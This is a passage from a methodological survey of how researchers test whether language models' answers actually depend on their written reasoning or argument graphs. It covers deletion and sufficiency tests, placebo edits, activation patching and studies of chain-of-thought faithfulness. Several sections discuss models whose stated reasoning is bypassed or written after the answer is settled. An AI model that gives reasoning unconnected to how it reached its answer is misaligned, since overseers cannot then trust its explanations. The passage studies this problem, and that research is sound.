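When a claim has two equal supporters, each can largely replace the other, so deleting one has little effect. Deleting both lowers the claim's strength by 0.455, more than twice the sum of their separate scores. The verdict stays the same if either supporter is deleted but changes if both are. Someone who added up the arguments' scores would conclude that they had weakened the claim, when they had actually strengthened it.

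The last row involves no redundancy. A claim that starts at 0.8 can fall by 0.8 but rise by only 0.2. If the attack is stronger than the support, the claim therefore falls four times as far as it would rise if the support were stronger by the same amount. As a result, the effect of deleting one argument depends on whether the other is present.

Jin and colleagues discard new arguments whose text is too similar to what the graph already contains, partly because deleting an argument is less informative when a near-duplicate remains. This wouldn't remove two different reasons that are each sufficient for the answer, such as "it reduces swelling" and "it relieves pain".

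### Damaging the graph that a checker uses

A program can also use a graph to check answers instead of computing them. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, do this for causal questions that have several correct answers. For example, to estimate a drug's effect on recovery, a researcher has to adjust for variables that affect both who takes the drug and who recovers, such as age, and more than one set of variables may be suitable. A model answers each question eight times. A program then puts every response through six checks, several of which use the causal graph, and picks the response that passes the most. In their main comparison, this gave a correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 30.9% for choosing the most common answer.

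They then damaged the graph that the program used, keeping the model's responses the same:

| Graph given to the checker | Gain over choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|
| Intact | 14.7 points |
| 10% of links deleted | 13.7 points |
| 10% of links reversed | 11.5 points |
| 25% of links changed in mixed ways | 10.4 points |
| Fully corrupted | 6.6 points |

The program's code makes it use the graph, yet deleting a tenth of the links reduced the gain by only 7%, and reversing a tenth reduced it by 22%. The effects were limited because most links are irrelevant to any particular question. Vaidya and colleagues prove that a graph's overall accuracy can be almost unrelated to whether it gives the right answer. Suppose age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, and the graph also contains 100 unrelated links. If someone deletes only the link from age to recovery, the graph still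 matches the original with an F1 score of 0.995, but it wrongly implies that no adjustment for age is needed. Conversely, someone could reverse 99 links between unrelated variables without changing the answer about the drug. A language model could likewise be using its graph even if random edits to the graph barely change the model's accuracy.

The gain that remains with a fully corrupted graph is harder to explain. Reversing every link still leaves the same variables connected, and a variable in the middle of a chain blocks the path in either direction, so some of the program's checks would still give the right result. The gains are averages, so they don't show how often the program picked a different response. The benchmark supplied these graphs, so the test covers how a program uses a graph, not whether a model's own graph was accurate.

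Vaidya and colleagues also edited the responses, which shows more clearly what dependence looks like. As a placebo edit, they renamed the variables consistently, and all 19,176 scores stayed the same. Swapping the final answer lowered the scores of all 6,983 responses that had passed all six checks. Few language models are likely to show such a clear contrast, but it is a useful standard to compare them with.

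### What it costs in accuracy

Handing the verdict to a formula could make the answers worse, because the formula can use only what the model has put into the graph. Freedman and colleagues tested this on true-or-false claims about common misconceptions, multi-step general knowledge and medicine. These are the averages over their 22 combinations of model and dataset, for graphs with one supporter and one attacker:

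| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.69 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.67 |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at the model's own confidence | 0.67 |
| The model's confidence in the claim, without arguments | 0.66 |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 0.61 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't compromise accuracy. This is roughly right if the model also scores the claim itself, but accuracy falls considerably if the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments determine the verdict. GPT-4o, the largest model in the main comparison, was right about 85% of the medical claims when asked directly, 83% with arguments and its own confidence in the claim, and 74% with arguments alone. Adding a second layer of arguments made little difference on average.

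ArgRAG shows no such loss of accuracy. Using ten passages and GPT-4.1-mini, it judged 89.8% of public-health claims correctly. The same model got 83.8% right without passages and at most 67.0% when it read the passages and gave the verdict directly. However, when the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG asks it for a verdict, so part of ArgRAG's accuracy may come from the model's unaided answers.

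A program can even get right answers that the model never gives. In another experiment by Vaidya and colleagues, a model read a text, wrote a causal graph and answered a question, eight times. A program then merged the eight graphs and computed an answer from the result. When the text described causal mechanisms without listing the links, the program was right 96.7% of the time, while at least one of the model's eight answers was right only 82.4% of the time. When all eight answers were wrong, the graphs often still contained enough information to find the correct answer. Senatorov and colleagues found a similar gap with redefined arithmetic, where executing the model's graphs gave far better results than using its answers.

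The advantage disappeared for narratives with distracting details, where the model rarely recovered the whole graph. On these narratives, the program was right 83.7% of the time, and checking the model's answers one by one did about as well, at 85.6%.

### Are such systems faithful by construction?

Freedman and colleagues argue that an ArgLLM explains its verdicts faithfully because it computes them from the graph, just as the rules of a decision tree faithfully explain the tree's output. Zhu and colleagues make the same argument for ArgRAG. The argument is correct for the last step, from graph to verdict, because anyone with the graph can repeat the calculation and see exactly what each score contributed.

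A model still produces the arguments and scores, and the graph may not show why. The model writes a supporting argument and an attacking argument because the prompts ask for them, and they may not have influenced its view of the claim. The prompt for scoring an argument also includes the statement the argument is about, so a model that already believes the claim might give the supporting argument a high score and the attacking argument a low one. If a hint in the prompt leads the model to score the supporting argument at 0.9, the graph will contain that score but not the hint.

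The claim's base score raises this problem most directly, because the graph contains no reasons for it. In one example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporter scored at 0.85, an attacker scored at 0.70 and a final strength of 0.75. With a neutral base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give 0.575, so the model must have scored the claim itself at about 0.71. The system would therefore have accepted the claim without any arguments. If the model scores a claim at 0.9, the attack must exceed the support by 0.44 to overturn it.

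Most of the accuracy seems to come from this score, which the graph doesn't explain. Verdicts based on the model's confidence alone were right 66% of the time, and adding arguments raised that only to 67%. The arguments may still have changed many individual verdicts, in both directions.

Starting every claim at 0.5 removes this score, but the model still influences the other scores. ArgRAG also starts every passage at 0.5, so the model supplies only the labels for the links. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence by how accurate the resulting verdicts are, but even a method that leads to more accurate verdicts can produce scores that don't reflect the quality of the arguments.

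Some designs also let the final answer depend on something outside the graph. ARGORA asks a model to judge the debate without seeing the graph or its scores. If this judge chooses a different answer and is sufficiently confident, ARGORA looks for a single link whose deletion would make the graph agree with the judge. It adopts the judge's answer if the gain in agreement outweighs the disturbance to the graph. Jin and colleagues include this step so that an outside opinion can correct the graph's errors. The edited graph then implies the final answer, but the link was deleted because of the judge's opinion.

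Defenders of these systems can reply that the explanation is meant to cover the system's verdict, not the model's inner workings. A decision tree is no less transparent because its user doesn't know why the training data led to a particular threshold. Similarly, a doctor who disagrees with the 0.7 for "ibuprofen reduces swelling" can lower it and see the effect on the verdict without knowing where the number came from. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't guarantee that an edit to the reasoning will have the effect it should on the answer. This is a good reply for someone who needs to check and correct individual decisions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model has a hidden bias, because the bias would already be in the scores.

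An experimenter could test the scores themselves by editing the arguments and asking the model to rate them again. One such edit would replace the supporting argument "ibuprofen reduces swelling" with "ibuprofen tablets are often white" and keep the claim the same. If the model still gave the argument about 0.7, the score would reflect the model's opinion of the claim more than the argument's content. If the score fell close to 0, the model would at least be responding to that content.

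## What does it show when the answer stays the same?

Suppose an experimenter changes the truck's weight in P1 from 18 t to 24 t and the model still answers "may cross". The experimenter can't check a formula to see why the answer stayed the same, as they could if a program had computed it, and this result can come about in at least six ways.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Control |
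|---|---|---|
| Weak edit: the graph still implies the old answer, or only slightly weakens it | A larger edit changes the answer | Work out the target first, vary the size of the edit and measure the model's confidence |
| Failed computation: the model can't work out what the graph implies | The model also fails on an ordinary problem with the same numbers | Set that problem, or give the last step to a tool |
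| Bypass: the model gets the answer from the question or from memory | The answer survives the removal of the whole graph | Ask without the graph, and take the facts out of the question |
| Preference for the question: the model compares the two sources and finds the question more credible | The answer changes if there is good reason to believe the graph | State which source is newer or more reliable |
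| Repair: the model notices the error and restores the old value | The text after the edit returns to 18 t | Let the model write on, and use an edit that contradicts nothing else |
| Redundancy: another statement supplies the same fact | Editing one source changes nothing, but editing all of them changes the answer | Edit the sources together |

### Telling the explanations apart

A change to 19 t is too weak because the target is still "may cross". An edit can also lower the model's confidence without changing its answer, which the flip rate doesn't measure. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how far an edit lowers the log-probability of the original answer. They gave four models the same exam questions in eight languages and replaced one word of the reasoning with its antonym. By their count, the models relied on their reasoning for 4% of answers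 in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text to learn from.

Because the questions are the same in both languages, this comparison also tests bypass by memory. On subjects that mainly need knowledge, the edit changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On subjects that mainly need reasoning, the counts were 73 and 40. This fits the idea that the models recall facts in English and depend on their written reasoning when they can't recall them. However, only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were valid, against 97% in English. Also, within a single language, the answers a model was less sure of didn't depend more on its reasoning than its other answers did, which is surprising if failed recall is the whole explanation.

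If there are enough possible answers, a failed computation usually looks different from the other cases. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) has models track four letters as they swap places among four boxes, writing out the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaces one arrangement with a wrong one and lets the model continue. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, reached the arrangement implied by the edit 16% of the time, returned to the true one 4% of the time and ended in some other wrong arrangement 77% of the time. If the only options had been "may cross" and "may not cross", many of those errors would have matched the old answer and looked like insensitivity to the edit.

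The same experiment includes a control for whether models can bypass the written steps. When models that could otherwise do the task had to answer without writing any steps, they were right about 4% of the time on problems with four or more swaps, no better than guessing among the 24 arrangements. They couldn't bypass the steps, and the largest, Qwen3-14B, followed the edit at least 97% of the time. In fact-checking, by contrast, the models that Somov and colleagues tested were right 82% of the time, on average, without writing a checklist. Those models could therefore bypass the checklist, although a model that can do without one may still use it.

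Bypass and a preference for the question are harder to tell apart, because both predict the original answer whenever the question states the truck's weight. Adding "the truck took on more cargo after the question was written" should affect the answer only if the model compares the two sources. Stronger instructions to follow the structure had this kind of effect on Qwen-3 32B in fact-checking.

Repair is easy to recognise if the model writes "the question says 18 t, not 24 t", but a repair that the model doesn't write down looks exactly like bypass.

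### Two sources for the truck's weight

To see how redundancy works, take the version of the truck question in which the model has to get every fact from the graph and may answer "cannot tell". Add P6, "a weighbridge certificate gives the truck's weight as 18 t", and a second hyperedge from {P6, P2} to C1. If each label stands for "this statement is available", the graph now implies

C1 = P2 and (P1 or P6)

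"may cross" = C1 and C2.

The experimenter deletes statements and recalculates everything downstream:

| Deleted | Answer the graph implies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | May cross |
| P1 | May cross |
| P6 | May cross |
| P1 and P6 | Cannot tell |
| P2 | Cannot tell |

Deleting one source of the weight leaves C1 supported, but deleting both removes its support. The bridge limit, P2, belongs to both routes, so deleting it alone also removes the support. Corrupting the sources gives a similar pattern, except that if P1 reads 24 t and P6 still reads 18 t, the two statements contradict each other and the graph has no definite target. If both read 24 t, the target is "may not cross".

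By the everyday test of causation, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Removing either P1 or P6 alone doesn't change the model's answer. Someone who tested one statement at a time would therefore conclude that neither source of the weight affected the answer, even though the model needs at least one of them to answer.

*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) addresses this problem in abstract argumentation, where a graph contains only arguments and attacks. An argument is acceptable if all its attackers are rejected, and it is rejected if any attacker is accepted. In the paper's example of overdetermination, arguments α and β both attack γ, which attacks η. Either α or β is enough to defeat γ, so rejecting just one of them leaves η accepted.

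Their solution adapts the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causality. A set of facts is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both hold in the actual case.
2. Changing one or more of the facts, while holding some other facts at their actual values if necessary, changes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In the truck graph, P1 and P6 together meet all three conditions, so their joint presence is a cause of "may cross". P1 alone fails the second condition. Holding P6 at its actual value doesn't help, because P6 then stays in the graph. The set {P1, P6, P2} fails the third condition because P2 is a cause by itself.

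The clause about holding other facts fixed handles a different kind of backup, called preemption. Suppose the model uses the certificate (P6) only when no other weight is given. In the original run, it uses P1 and not P6. If the experimenter deletes P1, the model uses P6 instead and the answer stays the same, so P1 fails the but-for test again. But if the experimenter deletes P1 and also holds P6 unused, as it was in the original run, the answer becomes "cannot tell". P1 is therefore a cause on its own and P6 isn't.

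All five rows of the deletion table are the same whether the model used both sources or used one with the other as a backup, so deletions alone can't show which happened. To find out, an experimenter would probably need access to the model's internals, for example to hold the part of the computation that reads the certificate at its state in the original run.

### What deletion and sufficiency tests establish

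Let f(S) be the model's answer when only the statements in S remain, let N be the full set, and let a = f(N) be the original answer. Leaving random variation aside, the tests establish the following:

- **Single deletion.** If f(N without i) ≠ a, the model needed statement i given everything else. If the answer is still a, the remaining statements are enough, together with the question and the model's memory. The model may still have used i.
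- **Joint deletion.** If f(N without D) ≠ a, what remains is not enough. If no smaller deletion from D has this effect, every statement in D is part of a cause.
- **Sufficiency.** If f(K) = a, the statements in K are enough. This is informative only if f(∅) ≠ a, meaning that the model does not give the same answer with no statements at all.

A graph with 20 statements has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so testing every combination is impractical, but the stated links narrow down which ones to test. To remove the support for C1, the experimenter has to delete at least one premise from every hyperedge leading to it, which in the truck graph means deleting P2 or deleting both P1 and P6. The experimenter must also delete C1 or have the model rewrite it. If the answer still stays the same, redundancy among the stated routes can't be the reason.

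Single edits to long reasoning traces seldom change the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the model could still reach the right answer in the vast majority of cases when one step was altered or removed and the rest were kept. The paper attributes this to redundancy. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), Zhai, Yan and colleagues cut correct traces short and forced the model to answer. Across four reasoning models and two mathematics benchmarks, the models could do without the last 61% to 93% of the steps on average. QwQ-32B wrote 23 steps for a typical grade-school problem but usually needed only the first.

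This is probably not all redundancy. Zhai and colleagues' measure starts at one step, so it doesn't test f(∅). A model that needs only the first step of a grade-school problem might have been able to answer from the question alone, which would be a bypass. Redundancy scores also depend on how the text is divided. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), the score was 0.33 with paragraphs as the unit of deletion and 0.51 with sentences. It also fell from 0.58 on easy problems to 0.34 on hard ones.

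*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tries to infer the number of routes from single deletions. It argues that if a model has k independent routes, each sufficient, then deleting a step should change at most 1/k of its answers. Deletions changed 37% of the answers of one model, MiniMax, which the paper takes to mean about three routes. The upper limit is correct, but the inference is wrong because if three routes are each sufficient, breaking one leaves two, and the answer should never change. The 37% more likely comes from a mixture of problems, some with a single route and others with several or with a bypass.

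*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) combines the two kinds of test using the probability of necessity and sufficiency. In its standard form, this is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it. It is zero for both P1 and P6 in the two-source graph. The paper uses its version of the measure to remove unnecessary steps from training examples. If a model trained on those examples learned to write fewer duplicate premises, single deletions would become more informative.

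A statement can influence the answer without being needed. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), cutting off the end of a trace had less effect than inserting a wrong value there, and models often copied the wrong value into their answers. The models evidently didn't need that text but used it when it was present, so a deletion test alone would have missed its influence.

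### Harder tasks leave less room for bypass

A model can bypass its written reasoning only if it has another way to reach the answer, so it should do this less often on tasks it finds hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, test this with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They change one step, delete everything after it and have the model continue. Some edits change a number or an operation, and others insert a false claim, such as that a wrong option is clearly right.

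The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy on the benchmark in brackets:

| Model | Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Varied hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

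Edits lead Gemma and Llama to wrong answers more often where the models are less accurate. The comparison between subjects within MMLU is more convincing than the one between benchmarks, because all MMLU questions have the same format and received the same kinds of edit. The rate at which edits led Gemma to a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, doesn't fit the pattern as well. It was fairly inaccurate on grade-school arithmetic, yet edits rarely led it to a wrong answer.

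Jia and Mu also compared the same kinds of edit on an easy and a hard arithmetic task. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on the easy task and 64.5% on the hard one. For false verbal claims, the rates were 6.5% and 18.6%. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their regression to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of edit. But the type clearly matters on the hard task, where changed numbers caused far more wrong answers than false verbal claims. Adding 1 to a number had almost the same effect as doubling it and adding 3, so weak edits don't explain the low rate on grade-school problems.

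Jia and Mu classify 94.5% of Gemma's grade-school continuations as silent bypass, which would explain that low rate, but this label is less reliable than the wrong-answer rate. When they changed the instructions to the model that judged the continuations, the share of unharmed continuations labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed on 97.4% of 500 cases and found less explicit correction than the judge had. Even a perfect annotator can't tell whether Gemma ignored a changed number or silently restored the original from the question.

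The wrong-answer rate counts any wrong answer, including one that the edit doesn't imply, so some of its rise with difficulty may reflect fragile reasoning. Scoring errors also inflated the rate on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, the annotators found that edits had led to wrong answers in 24% of cases on that benchmark, while the paper's labels gave 44%. The order of the benchmarks was still the same, with 15% on MMLU and none on grade-school arithmetic.

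### Lanham and colleagues on task and model size

The finding that a model's reliance on its written reasoning varies with the task and the size of the model goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Lanham and colleagues gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut its reasoning short at each sentence, and in another they inserted mistakes and let it continue. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Without any reasoning, the model was right on 96% of the easiest science questions and 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed reasoning much less on the science questions.

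But a model can evidently follow its reasoning closely even when the reasoning barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than those in any other set except algebra.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues checked how often each model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, larger models also changed their answers less often, and every model changed its answers less often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that reasoning often becomes less faithful as models grow.

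Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Comparing answers with and without reasoning tests whether f(∅) = f(N), so it shows whether the model can bypass the reasoning, but not whether it would follow an edit. The result is also closely tied to accuracy, because a model that is right both times gives the same answer. Xin reports that a 2024 replication by Bentham and colleagues corrected the measure for models' bias toward certain answer options. After the correction, small models looked much less unfaithful, and the score closely tracked accuracy.

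When models need the written steps, larger ones follow them more. In the box task, the share of edits that Qwen3 models followed rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% at 14 billion. This is consistent with the earlier result, because larger models can answer easy tasks without reasoning and reason more reliably on hard ones. On problems with only two swaps, the post-trained Qwen3-14B was right 58% of the time without writing any steps, and Xin expects models to eventually rely less on the steps for such short problems. Much larger models may be able to skip the steps on longer problems too.

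Xin also argues that differences in ability don't fully explain the effect of model size, since the trend remains when the comparison includes only problems on which the model was correct up to the edited step. But a small model may get those steps right and still fail at the swaps that follow. A better comparison would include only problems that the model can also finish correctly from the unedited step.

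### From "unchanged" to "unfaithful"

An unchanged answer is good evidence that the answer didn't depend on a statement if the edited statement implied a different answer, the model could have worked out that answer, and no other source of the original fact remained. Even then, the original statement may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model compares 18 t with 20 t internally, writes down that comparison, and then answers from the internal result. Editing the written comparison doesn't change the answer, but the original text correctly described the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and Jia and Mu make the same point about high bypass rates.

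Sometimes a model is also right to keep its answer, as when models gave a function's true result despite an edited execution trace. Scoring this as unfaithful implies that the model should have followed the false premise. Xin makes a similar distinction to explain why another study found larger models more robust to mistakes in mathematical reasoning. Those mistakes usually contradict the problem, so a capable model can recalculate the value and recover.

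The box task has the same difficulty. Xin argues that a model could recover only by redoing all the earlier swaps, but the correct arrangement from the step before the edit is still in the text, and applying one swap to it would reveal the error. Qwen3-14B almost never did this, so the model whose answers depended most on its written steps also missed a mistake that a careful reader could have found.

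An experimenter can avoid penalising good judgement by putting the truck's weight only in the graph, or by asking the model to assume the graph is correct.

The case for unfaithfulness is much stronger when there is also evidence of how the model reached its answer instead. In Senatorov and colleagues' problems with redefined arithmetic, the answers often matched the solution under ordinary arithmetic, even though the model's own graph didn't imply that solution. An unchanged answer to the truck question would be similar evidence if the model wrote "may cross" whatever weight the graph gave, and also when the graph was missing.

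## What does it show when the answer changes too readily?

A changed answer needs as much checking as an unchanged one. Suppose the experimenter changes the truck's weight in P1 from 18 t to 24 t and the model now answers "may not cross". This shows that the model can use the weight in P1 when it differs from the weight in the question. It doesn't show that the original answer depended on P1, because both weights were 18 t in the original run and the model may have taken the weight from the question.

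A switch to the target answer is still better evidence than a switch to some other answer. But if placebo edits also change the answer, some of the switches to the target may be accidental.

### Reaching the target by another route

The simplest way to reach the target is to copy it. If the experimenter has corrected C1 by hand, the model can answer from C1 without using either weight. The closer an edited statement is to the answer, the less reasoning the model needs to give an answer that matches it.

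An edit can also create the reliance it was meant to detect. Suppose a model makes little use of the graph while the graph agrees with the question. Once an edit makes the two conflict, the model has to use one or the other, and it may use whichever weight it read last. The target answer then shows how the model resolves conflicts, which may not be how it reached its original answer.

Or the model may react to the number and ignore what it describes. To check this, the experimenter can leave P1 unchanged and add "the truck behind it weighs 24 t" as the last line. If the answer changes to "may not cross", then seeing the same change after editing P1 is poor evidence that the model used P1 as a premise.

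Sometimes other evidence makes these explanations less likely. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* changes a carried digit from 2 to 4 while a small model is multiplying 8493 by 7. The model then writes 59471 instead of 59451, although it could have worked out the correct digit again from the text. This result alone could reflect a habit of using the latest number. But when the model was trained to answer without written steps, it failed completely on large multiplications, so it probably needed the written digits in the original run too.

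### Reactions to wording

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how models react to harmless edits as well as harmful ones. They took problems that nine reasoning models had all solved, altered each model's own reasoning at one of five points, and had the model continue from there eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

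The models usually recovered, even from false mathematical facts and Wikipedia paragraphs in their reasoning. In mathematics, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models continued in the same assertive style. After a paraphrase, 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in unedited reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues think the models therefore checked their work less.

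However, the paraphrases replaced all the reasoning up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed only one step, so some of the drop may be due to how much text changed. A placebo edit should be about as large as the relevant edit, or comparing them will mix the effect of an edit's size with the effect of its meaning.

Adding one word that contains no information about the problem can change the result. In some tests on logic problems, experimenters replaced an early reasoning step with the opening of unrelated reasoning. Adding "Wait" after the replacement text raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points.

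Correct and incorrect edits can also lengthen the reasoning by similar amounts. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote 404% more text than in its original reasoning after another model added a step meant to be correct, and 390% more after another model added a wrong one, so the error can't explain the increase. Restarting the model from its own unedited text would show whether the interruption alone causes it.

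### Why sensitivity has to be specific

Suppose two models each answer 100 truck questions with "may cross" or "may not cross". Every relevant edit reverses the implied answer. These invented figures show how many answers change:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant edit | 80 | 80 |
| Placebo edit | 5 | 75 |

Model A's answer is 16 times as likely to change after a relevant edit as after a placebo edit, while Model B's is only 1.07 times as likely. Model B changes its answer after almost any edit. Its target rate would not show this, because there are only two possible answers. An experimenter who made only relevant edits would also miss it and conclude that the two models depend on their graphs equally.

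A rough correction assumes that relevant edits cause as much incidental disturbance as placebo edits. Let r be the rate of change after relevant edits and p the rate after placebo edits. If disturbance accounts for a share p of the answers, and the edited content changes a share s of the rest, then r = p + (1 − p)s, so

s = (r − p) / (1 − p).

This gives 0.79 for Model A and 0.20 for Model B. The 0.20 is uncertain, because a difference of five answers in 100 could easily be chance. The correction fails if one kind of edit is more disruptive than the other, for instance if the placebo changes one word and the relevant edit rewrites a paragraph.

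### Placebo edits in practice

The clearest recent example of specific sensitivity comes from flowcharts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, gave models the text of a flowchart's graph without the picture and asked questions such as which nodes directly follow a given node. They then reversed, deleted or redirected a link. For each edit that changed the correct answer, they made one of the same type elsewhere in the graph that did not. The table shows how often two of the models gave the original answer after a single edit:

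| Edit | Qwen3.5-4B, relevant | Qwen3.5-4B, irrelevant | Qwen3.5-122B, relevant | Qwen3.5-122B, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a link | 5.2% | 78.5% | 3.5% | 92.4% |
| Delete a link | 0.0% | 79.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Redirect a link | 0.7% | 74.3% | 0.0% | 93.2% |

Both models clearly distinguished links that mattered from links that didn't. The smaller one gave the original answer less often after irrelevant edits, but the edits may not be the reason, since it may also have made more mistakes on the intact graphs. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers only with the original ones, so the figures don't show how often a model reached the target answer. Following the graph was also unusually easy here, because the models had no picture to use instead and many questions were directly about the edited link.

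Other studies offer ways to make placebo edits. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) adds nodes to a graph of quantities while keeping the path to the solution intact. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edits logical statements and uses a theorem prover (a program that checks what follows from a set of premises) to confirm that the correct answer has not changed. Using a prover is safer than relying on a person's impression that an edit is harmless.

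The natural control for a deletion is to delete another step in the same response. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cuts off reasoning at steps that the model seems to have written after settling on its answer, and compares this with cutting it off at a matched step. Cutting at the suspect steps preserved or improved the answer more often, which supports the idea that many of them were not needed.

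A placebo condition helps only if researchers report each model's result. Pan and Pan made placebo edits to their arithmetic tasks, but used these to check the tasks rather than to measure how often each model's answer changed. Zhang and colleagues had well-matched controls but supplied the graphs themselves. No one seems to have run a similar test on graphs that models wrote.

### A chain of lookups

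*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* uses placebos and definite targets to study steps that a model wrote itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built 250 questions that each require two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented names, so a model can't answer from memory. A made-up two-step question might use these facts:

- The friend of Zorp is Blen.
- The teacher of Blen is Kuvo.
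- The teacher of Tarn is Mipo.

When asked for the teacher of Zorp's friend, the model writes "Step 1: Blen", "Step 2: Kuvo" and "Answer: Kuvo". For a text edit, the experimenters replace Blen with Tarn, delete everything after it and let the model continue. The target is then Mipo, Tarn's teacher.

They compared such edits with activation patching, which changes the model's internal values and leaves the text alone. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activations at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now writes "Paris", those activations were enough to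 produce that answer. If it still writes "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

For the lookup question, the experimenters run the model on a second version of the facts, in which Zorp's friend is Tarn, and save the activations at "Tarn" in the model's first step. In the original run, they then replace the activations at "Blen" with the saved ones. The text still reads "Blen", but the later layers receive the activations for "Tarn".

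Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane applied both methods to every step of the questions that a model had originally answered correctly and in the right format. For Qwen3-4B, this was 224 of the 250 questions:

| Intervention | Share of answers that became the target |
|---|---|
| Replace the name in a written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the activations at that step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations in at a random position outside the steps | 11.3% |
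| Patch the source fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The random patches are a control. They produced the target 11.3% of the time, which is probably more often than a lucky guess among many names would, perhaps because the model sometimes picks up "Tarn" from the wrong place. The 76.9% rate is still far higher, so the written steps clearly carried information that the model used in its answer.

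According to the paper, patching a step achieves about 96% of the possible effect, taking the 83% for the source fact as the maximum. The printed rates give a lower figure. Dividing 76.9 by 83 gives 93%, and using the slightly higher rate at layer 4, 78.3%, gives 94%. Subtracting the random-position rate from both 76.9 and 83 before dividing gives about 91%. Also, 83% isn't really the maximum, since text edits reached 88.2%. The error is small, and patching a step was still nearly as effective as patching the fact behind it.

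### Do text edits overstate reliance, or does patching miss it?

For 851 steps, the experimenters could compare the two methods directly. The paper gives the number of steps on which only one method produced the target, and the other counts follow from the rates:

| | Patching gives the target | Patching doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit gives the target | 640 | 111 |
| Text edit doesn't | 14 | 86 |

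The gap is (111 − 14)/851, or 11.4 percentage points. It was 20.2 points for two-step questions and 6.6 points for six-step questions.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how far the answer depends on the written steps, and advise treating scores from these edits as upper bounds. A model that had worked out the answer internally might still follow a new name when it reads one, while patching a written step would leave the internal result in place. This could explain why the gap was largest on two-step questions, which the model is most likely to be able to solve without writing anything down.

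But patching can also miss real dependence. A patch at layer 8 doesn't change the earlier layers, so later tokens can still pick up "Blen" from them. If two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch may cover only part of a name. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) point out in *Bypassing the Rationale* that information can leave a position before the patch is applied. By layer 20, patching a step in Qwen3-4B no longer had any effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane reasonably infer that the model had already read the step, not that the step was irrelevant. Some of that reading may have happened before layer 8 too.

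The patches to the source fact are the best evidence that patching misses some dependence. A model can't reliably find Zorp's friend without the fact that names the friend, so it almost certainly depends on that fact. Yet patching the fact produced the target only 83% of the time. The 17-point shortfall is larger than the gap between text edits and patching. Some of these failures may come from mistakes in later lookups, but the same mistakes could also follow a patch to a written step.

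Partial effects are common with patching. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), patching selected tokens in two models reproduced only 16% and 19% of the output difference caused by changing the prompt. These effects were still 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as those of patching random tokens.

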